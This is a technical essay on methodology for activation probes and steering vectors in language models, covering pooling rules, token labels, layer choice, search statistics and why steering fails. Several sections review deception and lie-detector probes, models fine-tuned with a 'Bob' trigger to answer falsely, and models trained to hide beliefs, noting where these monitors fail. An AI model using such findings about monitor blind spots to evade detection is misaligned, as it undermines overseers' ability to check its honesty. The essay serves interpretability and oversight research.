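Some features are spread over a whole text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They compared six pooling rules on datasets unlike the training data. Attention, averaging and a rule that weights tokens by their own scores did best, and the last token did consistently badly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the context of the whole conversation. Taking the maximum came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to show the stakes.

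The choice between the last token and the average can also change which layers seem to contain a feature. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model that has been told to avoid a concept still represents it. At the last token, the concept was easier to read than in prompts without it, but only in a few early layers. In the average over all tokens, it was readable in nearly every layer, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.919. A researcher who read only the last token might conclude that the model drops the concept in its later layers. But the average includes the instruction, so if the instruction names the forbidden concept, the probe may only be detecting the word.

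No single way of combining tokens works best on every dataset. EleutherAI compared averaging with the last token on two collections of datasets, using activations from two small Gemma models. Averaging was generally better on the first collection and the last token on the second. An attention probe with eight sets of weights mostly beat averaging on the first collection. It was not clearly better than the last token on the second, although in principle it could have learned to read only that token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics in text, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

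### A linear probe near chance and an attention probe at 88 per cent

The largest published gap between a single token and learned pooling comes from a study of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how early such a model settles on its answer. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, and trained probes to predict the option it would finally choose, whether right or wrong. They tested the probes at every point in the response, averaged the accuracy over these points for each question, and then averaged over questions.

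| Probe | Accuracy at its best layer |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.98 per cent |
| Linear probe | 31.85 per cent |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24 per cent |

Blind guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, or 28 per cent according to another figure in the paper, perhaps because the model doesn't choose the four letters equally often. The linear probe was therefore barely above chance. Someone who had trained only that probe could have reported that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't represent its answer linearly while it reasons.

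At each point in the response, the linear probe read only the activation of the token at that point, which could be a comma or the middle of a word, rather than the response's last token or an average. *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account published by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, calls it a single-token linear probe. The attention probe could use every token up to the same point. If the answer was readable at one early token, the attention probe could keep using that token for the rest of the response, but the linear probe lost access to it at the next step.

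The 56-percentage-point gap combines at least two differences, access to earlier tokens and learned weights on those tokens. A linear probe on the average of all tokens so far would separate them, because it has the same access but weights every token equally. A linear probe at one well-chosen token would show how much of the gap comes from reading arbitrary tokens. Boppana and colleagues report results for neither probe.

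The closest evidence comes from other models. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* trained linear probes at one fixed token, the last before the model begins its written reasoning. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. A linear probe can evidently predict an answer in advance if it reads the right token, so token choice probably explains a large part of the gap. The size of that part is uncertain because the models and tasks differ and because an AUROC isn't comparable with an accuracy over four options.

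A third possibility is that the answer is readable at many tokens but along different directions, for example one at commas and another at line breaks. A single linear probe for all positions would then fail. Separate linear probes for each kind of token would test this.

The random-label control doesn't show how much the attention probe computes by itself. Random labels have no connection with the questions, so no probe can predict them on new questions, however much it computes. Boppana and colleagues take their probe's low score on this control as evidence that it reads out information instead of doing extra computation, but a probe would score low either way. The control can reveal a leak between training and test data. Measuring the probe's own contribution would require a control such as the random network in the Othello studies.

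Two other facts make it unlikely that the probe works out the answers itself. Once it has weighted the tokens, it does nothing more than a linear probe does. The probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on MMLU-Redux also predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 67.77 per cent accuracy and no further training. The probe's high accuracy on MMLU-Redux near the start of a response can't be explained by its picking up an answer that the model has already written, though that may be all it does late in a response.

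The comparison also favoured the attention probe because the researchers searched for the best training settings using attention probes, then used the same settings for the linear probe. These settings can strongly affect a probe's score. The attention probe scored 87.98 per cent with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001, but about 25.5 per cent with 0.00001. The lower score would have looked like a null result.

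### Labels for responses and labels for tokens

Training on individual tokens requires a label for each one, but a label such as "deceptive" usually applies to a whole response. The simplest approach is to give every token the response's label. If only 5 of 100 tokens in a deceptive response show the deception, 95 per cent of its token labels are then wrong.

The general formula for label errors shows how badly this can hide a feature. Suppose that the other 95 tokens look like tokens from honest responses, and let A be the AUROC with correct token labels. The AUROC measured token by token with the copied labels is

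0.5 + (k/n)(A − 0.5).

With k/n = 0.05 and A = 0.98, it is 0.524. The probe is excellent and the measurement is almost at chance.

One remedy is to label the tokens individually. The forum post *Try training token-level probes* describes a small experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Its author had the language model Claude write pairs of answers such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "London". Another Claude model then marked which tokens made the wrong answers false. The author trained four logistic-regression probes on layer 12:

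- on the average activation of each text
- on its last token
- on every token, with the label of the whole answer
- on every token, with its own label

The first two did about equally well. The third did badly, as expected when the two sentences differ only in their last word. The fourth responded almost only to the false words. It also classified whole statements better than the averaging probe, although it was trained on only 114 statements and the other probes on more than 600.

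The result is promising, but it comes from one tiny model and one narrow kind of text, and the method worked less well on statements in another format. The author chose the strength of the penalty on large weights using the test data, and tested the token-level probe on a different set from the other probes. About 30 per cent of the wrong answers were excluded because the labelling model had marked none of their tokens as false, so the remaining ones may have been easier.

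A subtler problem is that token labels mark where a reader can see the falsehood, which may not be where a probe can read it from the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark found that the full stop after a false statement can also carry information about its falsehood. Labelling that full stop "neutral" would train the probe to ignore a good signal. The forum experiment avoided full stops because the labelling model often left them out.

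Multiple-instance learning needs no token labels. It assumes that a positive response contains at least one positive token and that a negative response contains none. The simplest version trains a probe on the highest token score in each response. One high score is enough for a positive response, while training on a negative response lowers whichever token scores highest until no token has a high score.

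In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use a three-step version to classify statements as true, false or neither. They first train a linear classifier on whole statements, each treated as a set of tokens. They then relabel the highest-scoring tokens in the positive statements as positive and all other tokens as negative. Finally, they train an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only the decisive word, "Latvia", may get a positive label. Across 16 models and three datasets, the multi-token probe beat a linear classifier on the last token in 46 of 48 comparisons.

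The assumption behind multiple-instance learning fits a false name or a single deceptive sentence better than it fits the stakes of a conversation, which may not show in any single token. The method can also settle on the wrong tokens. If deceptive responses in the training data contain more bullet points, a bullet point may get the highest score in the first step, and the relabelling then reinforces the mistake. Marking the relevant tokens in a few dozen responses would reveal this without the work of labelling the whole dataset. The forum post compared token labels only with averaging and the last token, so it is still unclear whether full token labels are worth the effort.

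### Comparing rules on the same data

To choose between the rules, researchers can train a probe with each one on the same texts and look at the scores of individual tokens in held-out texts. High scores on a few tokens favour the maximum or an attention probe, while a small shift across all tokens favours averaging. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging worked best with small training sets, and that attention probes needed more examples to reach their full accuracy.

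The researcher also has to decide which tokens to pool. In another small forum experiment by a single author, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this choice changed whether a probe tended to score deceptive responses above or below honest ones. The author trained probes on 287 role-playing responses, some honest and some deceptive, and tested them on 912 responses from a different task, in which the deceptive ones gave wrong answers on purpose. Averaging over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, and averaging over its last four tokens gave 0.577. When the author replaced every response with a fixed sentence that stated the same answer, the AUROC was 0.428 for the whole response and 0.385 for the last four tokens.

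Neither probe is a usable detector. The author fitted a new probe for each rule, so the change in score may come from the probes as well as from the tokens they read. A question's source dataset alone also predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.946. Even so, a report giving only the layer and probe type would have left out the choice of rule, which moved the score from far below chance to slightly above it.

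## Choosing which layer to read

Besides a token or pooling rule, the researcher must choose which layer the probe reads from. A feature that is easy to read at one layer can be nearly unreadable at another, even at the same token.

### Why depth matters

A model has to compute a feature before a probe can read it. The first layers have little information beyond the tokens themselves, and the model needs several layers to determine whether a sum is correct or a review is favourable. In Jayabahu's game, for instance, the inferred bit became readable several layers later than the two facts it depends on.

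A feature can also become harder to read after the model has computed it. The residual stream is a running sum, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. But later layers keep adding other things. Suppose the two classes are three standard deviations apart along some direction at layer 15, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If the next ten layers triple the spread along that direction without changing the gap between the classes, the separation falls to one standard deviation and the AUROC to 0.76. A probe can partly avoid this by finding a direction with less of the new variation. Near the end of the network, much of what the layers add helps predict the next token, because the model computes its prediction from the last layer's vector.

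Features differ in how their readability changes with depth. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes at every layer to identify the token that an activation belongs to. The models included several versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Token identity was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read around the middle of the network. Its readability then partly recovered before declining again near the end.

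The recovery shows that the information was still in the middle layers. Earlier tokens can supply only what could be guessed from the preceding words, so anything else a probe detects about a token's identity at a late layer must have passed through that token's own middle-layer activations. A researcher who probed only the middle layers would have underestimated what those activations contain.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested each layer's activations on a standard collection of tasks that depend on a text's meaning. Scores for classification, retrieval and similarity rose through the early layers, dipped at about 40 to 60 per cent of the network's depth and recovered in later layers. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the very last. The common advice to read the middle layers would have been poor for these tasks.

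### How the best layer moves with the token

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, measured how much the best layer depends on the way one reads a word. They took 58 properties of English words, mostly from human ratings and reaction times, such as how pleasant a word is or how early in life people learn it. They then trained linear probes to predict each property at every layer of ten models. Five were left-to-right models and five were encoders, in which each token can attend to the whole text. They obtained each word's activations in three ways:

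- from the word on its own
- from the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- from 50 ordinary sentences containing the word, averaging the activations

Probes scored lower on every property when words were given without context, and their scores peaked more sharply and in later layers. With either kind of context, probes kept 80 to 90 per cent of their best score over much of the network. The choice of layer therefore matters most when scores are already low. Changing the method of obtaining activations made about as much difference as changing the model.

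Some of the pattern held across models. The layers where word frequency was easiest to read came earlier than those for pleasantness or concreteness, and the final layer was not the best for any property in any model. Tikhomirova and Wulff say that a low score means a property is less accessible, not that it is absent.

The evidence against late layers is stronger for left-to-right models than for encoders. The study's main score is the variance a probe explains minus the variance it explains when trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label value was always negative, as low as −0.58, because a probe that has fitted noise does worse on new words than guessing the average. Subtracting it therefore raises the score most at layers where probes overfit most. With this score, 7 per cent of the best layers in encoders were in the last fifth of the network, compared with 30 per cent without the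 subtraction. In left-to-right models, the figure was below 1 per cent either way.

The best layer can depend on the token, so the grid described earlier has to cover every combination of token and layer. Suppose a model computes whether a statement is false at the statement's last word, in layer 10, and attention copies the result to the full stop in layer 14. A researcher who compares tokens only at layer 12 will find nothing at the full stop and rule that token out, even though the feature is present there from layer 14 onwards.

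### Copying a layer from another study

Many researchers probe the layer that worked in an earlier study, or one at the same relative depth, instead of training the same probe at every layer (a layer sweep). Two recent studies show how wrong this choice can be. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and chose the best layer for each of six models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. It then used the same training set for a truthfulness probe on Qwen3 32B and chose layer 47 after searching every layer.

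| Probe | Model | Number of layers | Layer used | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| Grammaticality | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 | 34% |
| Grammaticality | Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| Grammaticality | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| Grammaticality | OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Grammaticality | OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Deception | Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 22 | 28% |
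| Truthfulness | Qwen3 32B | 64 | 47 | 73% |

Using the relative depth of Llama 3.3 70B's best layer would have meant reading Qwen3 32B at layer 18 instead of layer 47. Even the best layers of the two smaller Llama models differ by almost a third of the network's depth. The table doesn't show how much worse the other layers are, and the best layer may be only slightly better than its neighbours. For grammaticality, the difference may often be small, because Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over most layers. The search on Qwen3 32B also covered ten wordings of the instruction, so layer 47 is the best layer for one of them but not necessarily for the others.

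### Truth in models trained to give false answers

A layer can also mislead when every probe scores well on ordinary test data. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, the model judged whether a sum was right. With Bob in the prompt, it learned to accept a sum only if the first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve tasks, which produced 96 such models.

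The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer on Alice's prompts and tested it on Bob's. This is another case of aliasing, because the correct answer and the model's answer are the same on every one of Alice's prompts. On Bob's prompts, probes from the middle layers mostly followed the truth. Later layers were less predictable, and their probes sometimes followed the false answer instead. (Jayabahu also found a probe that reversed only in late layers.)

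When the model answers as Bob, the truth can still be read from its final layer, though someone who had tested only a late layer might have concluded otherwise. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with the correct labels. At the final layer, it had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's prompts. A likely explanation for why probes trained on Alice's prompts fail on Bob's at late layers is that the middle layers represent whether the statement is true before the model has settled on its answer, so a probe trained there has little else to learn. The late layers represent both, and because the two match on Alice's prompts, a probe trained on those prompts can't learn which one to use.

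An ordinary layer sweep doesn't reveal this problem, because a late layer can score as well as a middle one on held-out prompts from Alice. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts satisfied

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5).

If the best layer scores 0.98, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.956. The rule needs no examples of false answers, which is useful to someone who doesn't know whether a model gives any.

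With this rule, the best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. This probe reads the prompt twice, once with each possible answer attached. Zero per cent means matching a probe trained on Bob's answers, and 100 per cent means matching a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the best type of probe recovered 75 per cent, an AUROC of 0.79 where the two ends of the gap were 0.53 and 0.87. An ordinary logistic-regression probe at the end of the prompt recovered 68 per cent on the hard questions.

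Later work has had less success detecting falsehoods this way. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that they express in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the resulting falsehoods reliably, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. These results suggest that a keyword such as "Bob" is an easy case, though neither shows that the probes read the wrong layers.

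The choice of layer still matters in these harder cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested new probes on seven of Cooney's models. Linear probes that read a single layer, at the last token of the answer, had median scores between 0.74 and 0.86 at four layers from 55 to 90 per cent of the network's depth. The paper's full probe scored about 0.95 and Cooney's best probe about 0.76, calculated from the reported differences. A single-layer probe could therefore have looked slightly worse than Cooney's best probe or clearly better, depending on which of the four layers it read.

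### A dispute about late layers

The most direct argument over the choice of layer followed Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). The two philosophers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, reading the last word of each statement at layers 52, 56 and 60. They chose late layers because a model seems likely to process grammar and word meanings before it computes whether a statement is true.

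The probes did fairly well on topics they hadn't seen in training. On scientific facts, for example, they classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements correctly. On negated versions of such statements, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. Across two topics and three layers, five of the six results for negated statements were below chance. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

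Levinstein and Herrmann also published a shorter version online, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. A commenter there objected to reading only the last token at a late layer. The commenter thought that early and late layers deal more with individual tokens and middle layers more with concepts, and recommended training a probe at every layer, choosing the best on held-out data, and averaging the scores over all tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, this method had led to layer 22 of 80. The deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues uses the same layer of the same model, so the two results may not be independent evidence.

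The objection is fair for this experiment, because all three layers are in the last 14 per cent of the network and the results can't show how a middle layer would have done. With negated companies in the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose from 53 per cent at the last layer to 57 per cent at layer 56 and 60 per cent at layer 52. But layer 56 did best on negated companies, so there is no clear trend across layers.

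But a better layer wouldn't answer Levinstein and Herrmann's main argument, which is about generalisation. A researcher can train a truth probe only on statements she can label with confidence. In those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. Choosing the layer with the best held-out score doesn't help, because the held-out statements are also ones she could label with confidence.

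Other studies support parts of both positions. Bürger and colleagues found the direction that reverses with negation at layer 12 of 32, so moving to a middle layer isn't enough to avoid it. Results from Mallen and colleagues suggest that the layer can still influence which of two coinciding features a probe learns.

### Reading every layer at once

A researcher can avoid choosing a layer by joining the activations of all layers into one long vector. A linear probe on this vector can match any single-layer probe by giving the other layers a weight of zero, but it may do worse when data is limited because it has many more weights to fit. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per layer, so a probe on all 32 layers has 131,072 weights.

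Wang and colleagues tried both approaches for grammaticality. They trained probes on sentences from newspapers and books, and on copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On benchmarks written by linguists, the single-layer probes distinguished good sentences from bad ones better than the model's own probabilities did. On one benchmark, the probe for Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for the probabilities.

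For the joined layers, they used a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero, then fitted a new probe on the remaining entries. The probe worked well with only about ten entries, or 0.01 per cent of the total. Probes fitted on randomly chosen entries also did better than chance, which suggests that many parts of the network carry some of the signal.

The selected entries came from many layers and were most common in the last one, but the best single layers were mostly in the middle. Both can be true because a layer with a few individually informative entries can still do worse than another when a probe uses all the entries in a layer. The penalty also tends to pick one entry from a group that carries the same information, so the number of entries selected from a layer is a poor guide to how much information the layer contains.

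Wang and colleagues don't compare their best single-layer probes with a probe that uses the joined activations from all layers, so their study doesn't show which approach is better. When a feature seems absent, the joined probe is a useful addition to the layer sweep because it can combine weak signals from several layers. It can't replace the sweep, because it may fail from too little data even when the feature is present.

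### What a search costs

Trying many settings makes it less likely that a researcher misses a feature, but more likely that she finds one that isn't there. Ten token positions in a 32-layer model give 320 probes. Suppose that the activations contain nothing about the label, that the classes are balanced, and that she tests every probe on the same 100 examples. Each probe then gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the 320 scores were independent, the best would average about 64 per cent, and the chance that at least one reached 65 per cent would be

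1 − (1 − 0.00176)³²⁰ ≈ 0.43,

where 0.00176 is the probability that a single guessing probe gets at least 65 right. Reported on its own, a score of 65 per cent would look highly significant. If she also tried four pooling rules and five penalty strengths, there would be 6,400 probes, and the best would average over 68 per cent. More test examples help a great deal. With 1,000 of them, the best of 320 guessing probes would average only about 55 per cent.

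The simplest protection is to run only the chosen probe on the test set. That set shouldn't contain paraphrases or other near-duplicates of the examples used for choosing. Wang and colleagues went further by choosing the layer on their artificially damaged sentences and testing it on the linguists' benchmarks. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the most accurate of ten probes for each dataset and layer. If they measured accuracy on the test topics, luck in the test sample would have added about two percentage points at most, because each topic had at least 876 statements. That is too little to explain accuracies of around 80 per cent.

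If there are too few examples to set some aside for choosing, a permutation test on the maximum is a good alternative. The researcher records the best score in the whole grid. She then shuffles the labels, refits all 320 probes and records the best score again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a best score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

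A thousand shuffles require 320,000 fits, which is feasible for small probes. If the test examples weren't used in fitting, she can keep the probes fixed and shuffle only the test labels, which is much faster. Either way, she has to compare the real maximum with the maximum from each shuffle. Comparing each layer with its own shuffled baseline, as Tikhomirova and Wulff did, shows how well a probe does at that layer but doesn't correct for having picked the best layer. If the examples come in pairs or groups, the shuffling has to preserve that structure.

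A permutation test accounts for the dependence between the 320 scores. Each layer adds to the previous layer's vector, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. If the 320 probes behaved like 40 independent ones, the best score from guessing would average 61 per cent instead of 64. Similar scores at five neighbouring layers are much weaker evidence than five separate experiments, because one lucky pattern in the test set can raise all of them. A high score at a single layer with chance scores on both sides is also suspect, because a real feature would usually be readable at the neighbouring layers too.

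Correcting too strictly for the number of settings tried can make a real feature look absent. A researcher who tests one setting chosen in advance needs 59 correct answers out of 100 for significance at the 5 per cent level. If she treats 320 settings as independent and divides the 5 per cent among them (the Bonferroni correction), she needs 69. A probe with a true accuracy of 65 per cent would pass the first test about 91 per cent of the time and the second only about 23 per cent. She could instead use separate examples to choose the setting, but with 100 of them, and only one of the 320 settings carrying the signal, she would pick the right one little more than half the time. Her odds improve if neighbouring layers also carry the signal, as they usually do, and if she leaves out tokens that come before the text determines the feature.

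## When steering fails: the same choices in interventions

A researcher who doubts the result of a probe can try steering. If the output doesn't change, the model may lack the feature or not use it, or she may have chosen the wrong token or layer. She has to choose both twice, once to build the vector and once to add it, so a failed intervention has more possible causes than a failed probe.

### How steering works

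Suppose the feature is again whether a film review is favourable. Steering then takes four steps:

1. Run favourable and unfavourable reviews through the model and store the activations at one token and one layer.
2. Compute the difference in means, favourable minus unfavourable. This is the steering vector v.
3. Run the model on a new prompt and replace the activation h with h + a·v at certain tokens and layers. The number a sets the strength.
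4. Measure the output, for example by comparing the probabilities of "wonderful" and "terrible", or by having someone rate the texts that the model writes.

A probe can be trained at any of 160 combinations of token and layer in a 32-layer model with five candidate tokens. A steering vector can be built from the same 160 combinations, then added at any of 32 layers, to any of three sets of tokens, and at any of five strengths, which makes 76,800 combinations in total. Nobody tries them all, so researchers fix most of the settings by convention.

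Steering methods differ in how they build a vector and where they add it. An early method, activation addition, takes the difference in activations between two prompts and adds it at the first token of a new prompt. The better-known method from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and adds the vector at every token after the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies this method to three sizes of Llama 2. It builds a vector at every layer from the last token of each example, then adds it at every token, but only at the layer it came from, so it doesn't test whether a vector from one layer works at another.

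Whether steering works can depend on which tokens the vector is added to, as Zhao and colleagues found with their refusal direction. The vector's length also matters, because one that is too short has no effect and one that is too long makes the model write nonsense. Strengths are hard to compare between studies because some researchers multiply the raw vector by a coefficient, some first scale it to length 1, and others set its length to a fraction of the activation's.

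### A vector for long-term thinking

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a steering vector can change with the token it comes from. The researchers looked for a direction that separates short-term from long-term thinking in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. They used sentences with two possible endings, neither of which mentioned time. For example, "Organizational focus should be on" could end with "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or with "Culture-building and capability development".

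They used 300 such pairs and gave the model each sentence twice, once with each ending, as a user's message. They labeled each message by the ending it contained. They first read the last token of the prompt, which in this chat format is always the line break after the word "assistant". They then switched to the last token of the ending.

| | Line break after "assistant" | Last token of the ending |
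|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference in means | 2.62 | 30.30 |
| Accuracy of the best probe | about 93% | 99.2% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the first vector "essentially normalized noise". The probe results contradict this, because a probe can't reach 93 per cent on held-out pairs from noise. The test set was a fifth of the pairs, or 120 activations. The probe made about eight mistakes at the line break and one at the end of the message, so both tokens carried the distinction.

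The difference in length is also weaker evidence than it looks. The line break is the same token in every prompt, so its activations probably vary less than those of words such as "troubleshooting" and "development". A small gap between the averages can still be large relative to the spread. If each of the 2,560 entries has a standard deviation of s within each class, chance alone gives the difference between two averages of 300 examples a length of about

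s√(2 × 2,560/300) ≈ 4.1s.

Noise alone would therefore produce a length of 2.62 if s were about 0.6, but a far shorter one if s were 0.1. To tell whether the vector is just noise, one could build it separately from two random halves of the pairs and compute the cosine between the two results, which would be near zero if both were noise.

The researchers scaled the vector to length 1 before steering, so its original length didn't affect the steering strength. They report no steering results for the first vector. It may well have worked less well, but the published figures don't show that it would have failed.

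### What the new token contains

The last token of the ending may have given better results partly because its activations contain information about the wording. Probe accuracy was already about 80 per cent at layer 0, where activations contain little beyond the words. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50 per cent at every layer. This shows that the real labels were related to the text, but the relation could be only in the vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words would be a more informative baseline.

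Better evidence comes from a second dataset, whose endings do mention time, such as "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years". The probe from layer 26 classified more than 95 per cent of these correctly without further training, so it had evidently learned something more general than the first dataset's vocabulary.

The labels in both datasets describe the text, not the model's preference. Each message contained only one ending, so the model had nothing to choose between. A probe could therefore recognise long-term plans perfectly in a model that has no preference for them.

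The study's plots suggest that the line break may be a good place to look for the preference. In another experiment, the model chose between two investments, such as $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years. The researchers plotted the activations from 4,588 such prompts along their main directions of variation. At the token that closes the user's turn, prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily. Three tokens later, at "assistant", they formed separate groups. At the line break after "assistant", which the researchers had stopped using, the groups were separate even at layer 0.

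A probe might still succeed where these plots show overlap along the main directions. On the first dataset, similar plots showed no separation, yet a probe was almost perfect. The separation at layer 0 probably reflects something in the prompt that predicts the choice, such as a stated deadline, because a single layer is unlikely to compute which investment to choose.

To compare the two tokens more fairly, a researcher could show the model the two options in both orders, label each prompt by the option the model chose, build a vector at each token, and steer with each vector. The last token of an option might still be best for changing what the model writes about, and the line break for changing what it chooses.

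### Why the best layer for a probe can be a poor one for steering

The probe was most accurate at layer 26, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues built their vector there. They added it at all tokens, one layer at a time, from layer 19 to layer 27. On 20 new questions, they measured the difference in average log-probability per token between the long-term answer and the short-term one. Without steering, the difference was 0.17.

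| Layer where they added the vector | Score at strength 20 | Score at strength 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.40 | not tested |
| 27 | 0.35 | not tested |

Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At strength 20, the score rose by 0.55 at layer 19 but by only 0.23 at layer 26, the best layer for probing. The gap was wider when the model answered open-ended questions and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the answers from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Steering towards short-term thinking at strength 50 lowered the average rating by 5.7 points at layer 19 and by 0.1 at layer 26. Someone who had steered only at layer 26, and only towards short-term thinking, would have reported a null result.

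The study presents this as a gap between the best layers for reading a feature and the best layers for changing it. The claim about reading is weak, because probes were above 95 per cent accurate from about layer 17. That allows at most five mistakes in 120 test examples, so layer 26 beat layers 19 to 22 by at most four. The feature was easy to read in all of these layers, so the real finding is that steering worked less well in the later ones.

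Even that finding depends on how one measures strength. The researchers added a vector of the same length at every layer, but activations usually get longer with depth, so the same vector changes later layers proportionally less. Layer 25 needed a strength of 40 to reach 0.74, about the score that layer 19 reached with 20. If activations are about twice as long at layer 25 as at layer 19, those two strengths are equal relative to the activations, which explains the whole difference. The search also started at layer 19, which was among the best layers at strength 20, so the best layer may be earlier.

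Late steering is likely to be weaker, though, because a vector added at one layer can influence only the layers after it. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied activations between prompts, the attention steps with the largest effect on the choice were in layers 21 and 24, so a vector added at layer 26 cannot affect either.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of relative strength by setting the steering vector's length to 12 per cent of the activation's at every layer. They studied emotion in three models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound or images and tested on text did best at layer 27, the last layer. They built a vector for joy at each layer and added it while the model answered 30 neutral prompts. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that each answer expressed joy.

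| Layers where they added the vector | Change in probability of joy (95% interval) | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.021 (−0.078 to +0.128) | +0.019 |
| 18 | +0.152 (−0.004 to +0.313) | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 (+0.393 to +0.693) | −0.098 |

At layer 27, where probing worked best, steering with the joy vector had no more effect than steering with a random vector. This is the clearest case in which changing the layer reversed a null steering result. It is also an extreme case, because layer 27 is the last layer, followed only by the step that turns its activation into word probabilities.

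The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold gap, compares adding the vector at four layers with adding it at one. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27, and its interval just includes zero. A ratio means little when the effect in its denominator could be zero.

Across the three models, the best steering layer was between 48 and 74 per cent of the way through the network, while the best probing layer ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, unlike in the other two, the best probing layer came before the best steering layer. The temporal-preference result, at 53 to 61 per cent, is within the steering range. The middle of the network or slightly later is therefore a reasonable place to start a search, but four models are too few to justify skipping the search. Wang, Dang and colleagues credit Tan and colleagues with noticing earlier that steering is very sensitive to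 the layer and set-up.

Adding a vector at several layers can work when adding it at one layer fails. In *Stories in Space* (2026), linear probes performed close to their best at layer 9, but steering with the probe weights at one layer did not change the model's behaviour. The experimenters used probes at later layers to follow the added signal, which appeared at the target layer and disappeared a few layers later. When they steered a range of layers, the signal lasted until the output.

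They attribute the loss to self-repair, in which later layers cancel a change. If each layer cancelled 30 per cent of what remained, less than 3 per cent would be left after ten layers. Steering several layers replaces some of what is lost, but it also adds a larger total change, so a fair comparison would give the single layer a stronger push as well. Following the signal with probes is useful after any failed intervention. If the signal dies out on the way, the null result says little about whether the model uses the feature. (A later probe may also miss a signal that survives, if the feature has a different direction at that layer.)

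### A good probe direction can be a poor steering direction

Steering can also fail at the right layer and token because the vector points in the wrong direction. Researchers often steer with the weights of a successful probe, but the direction that best separates two classes is usually not the direction in which they differ.

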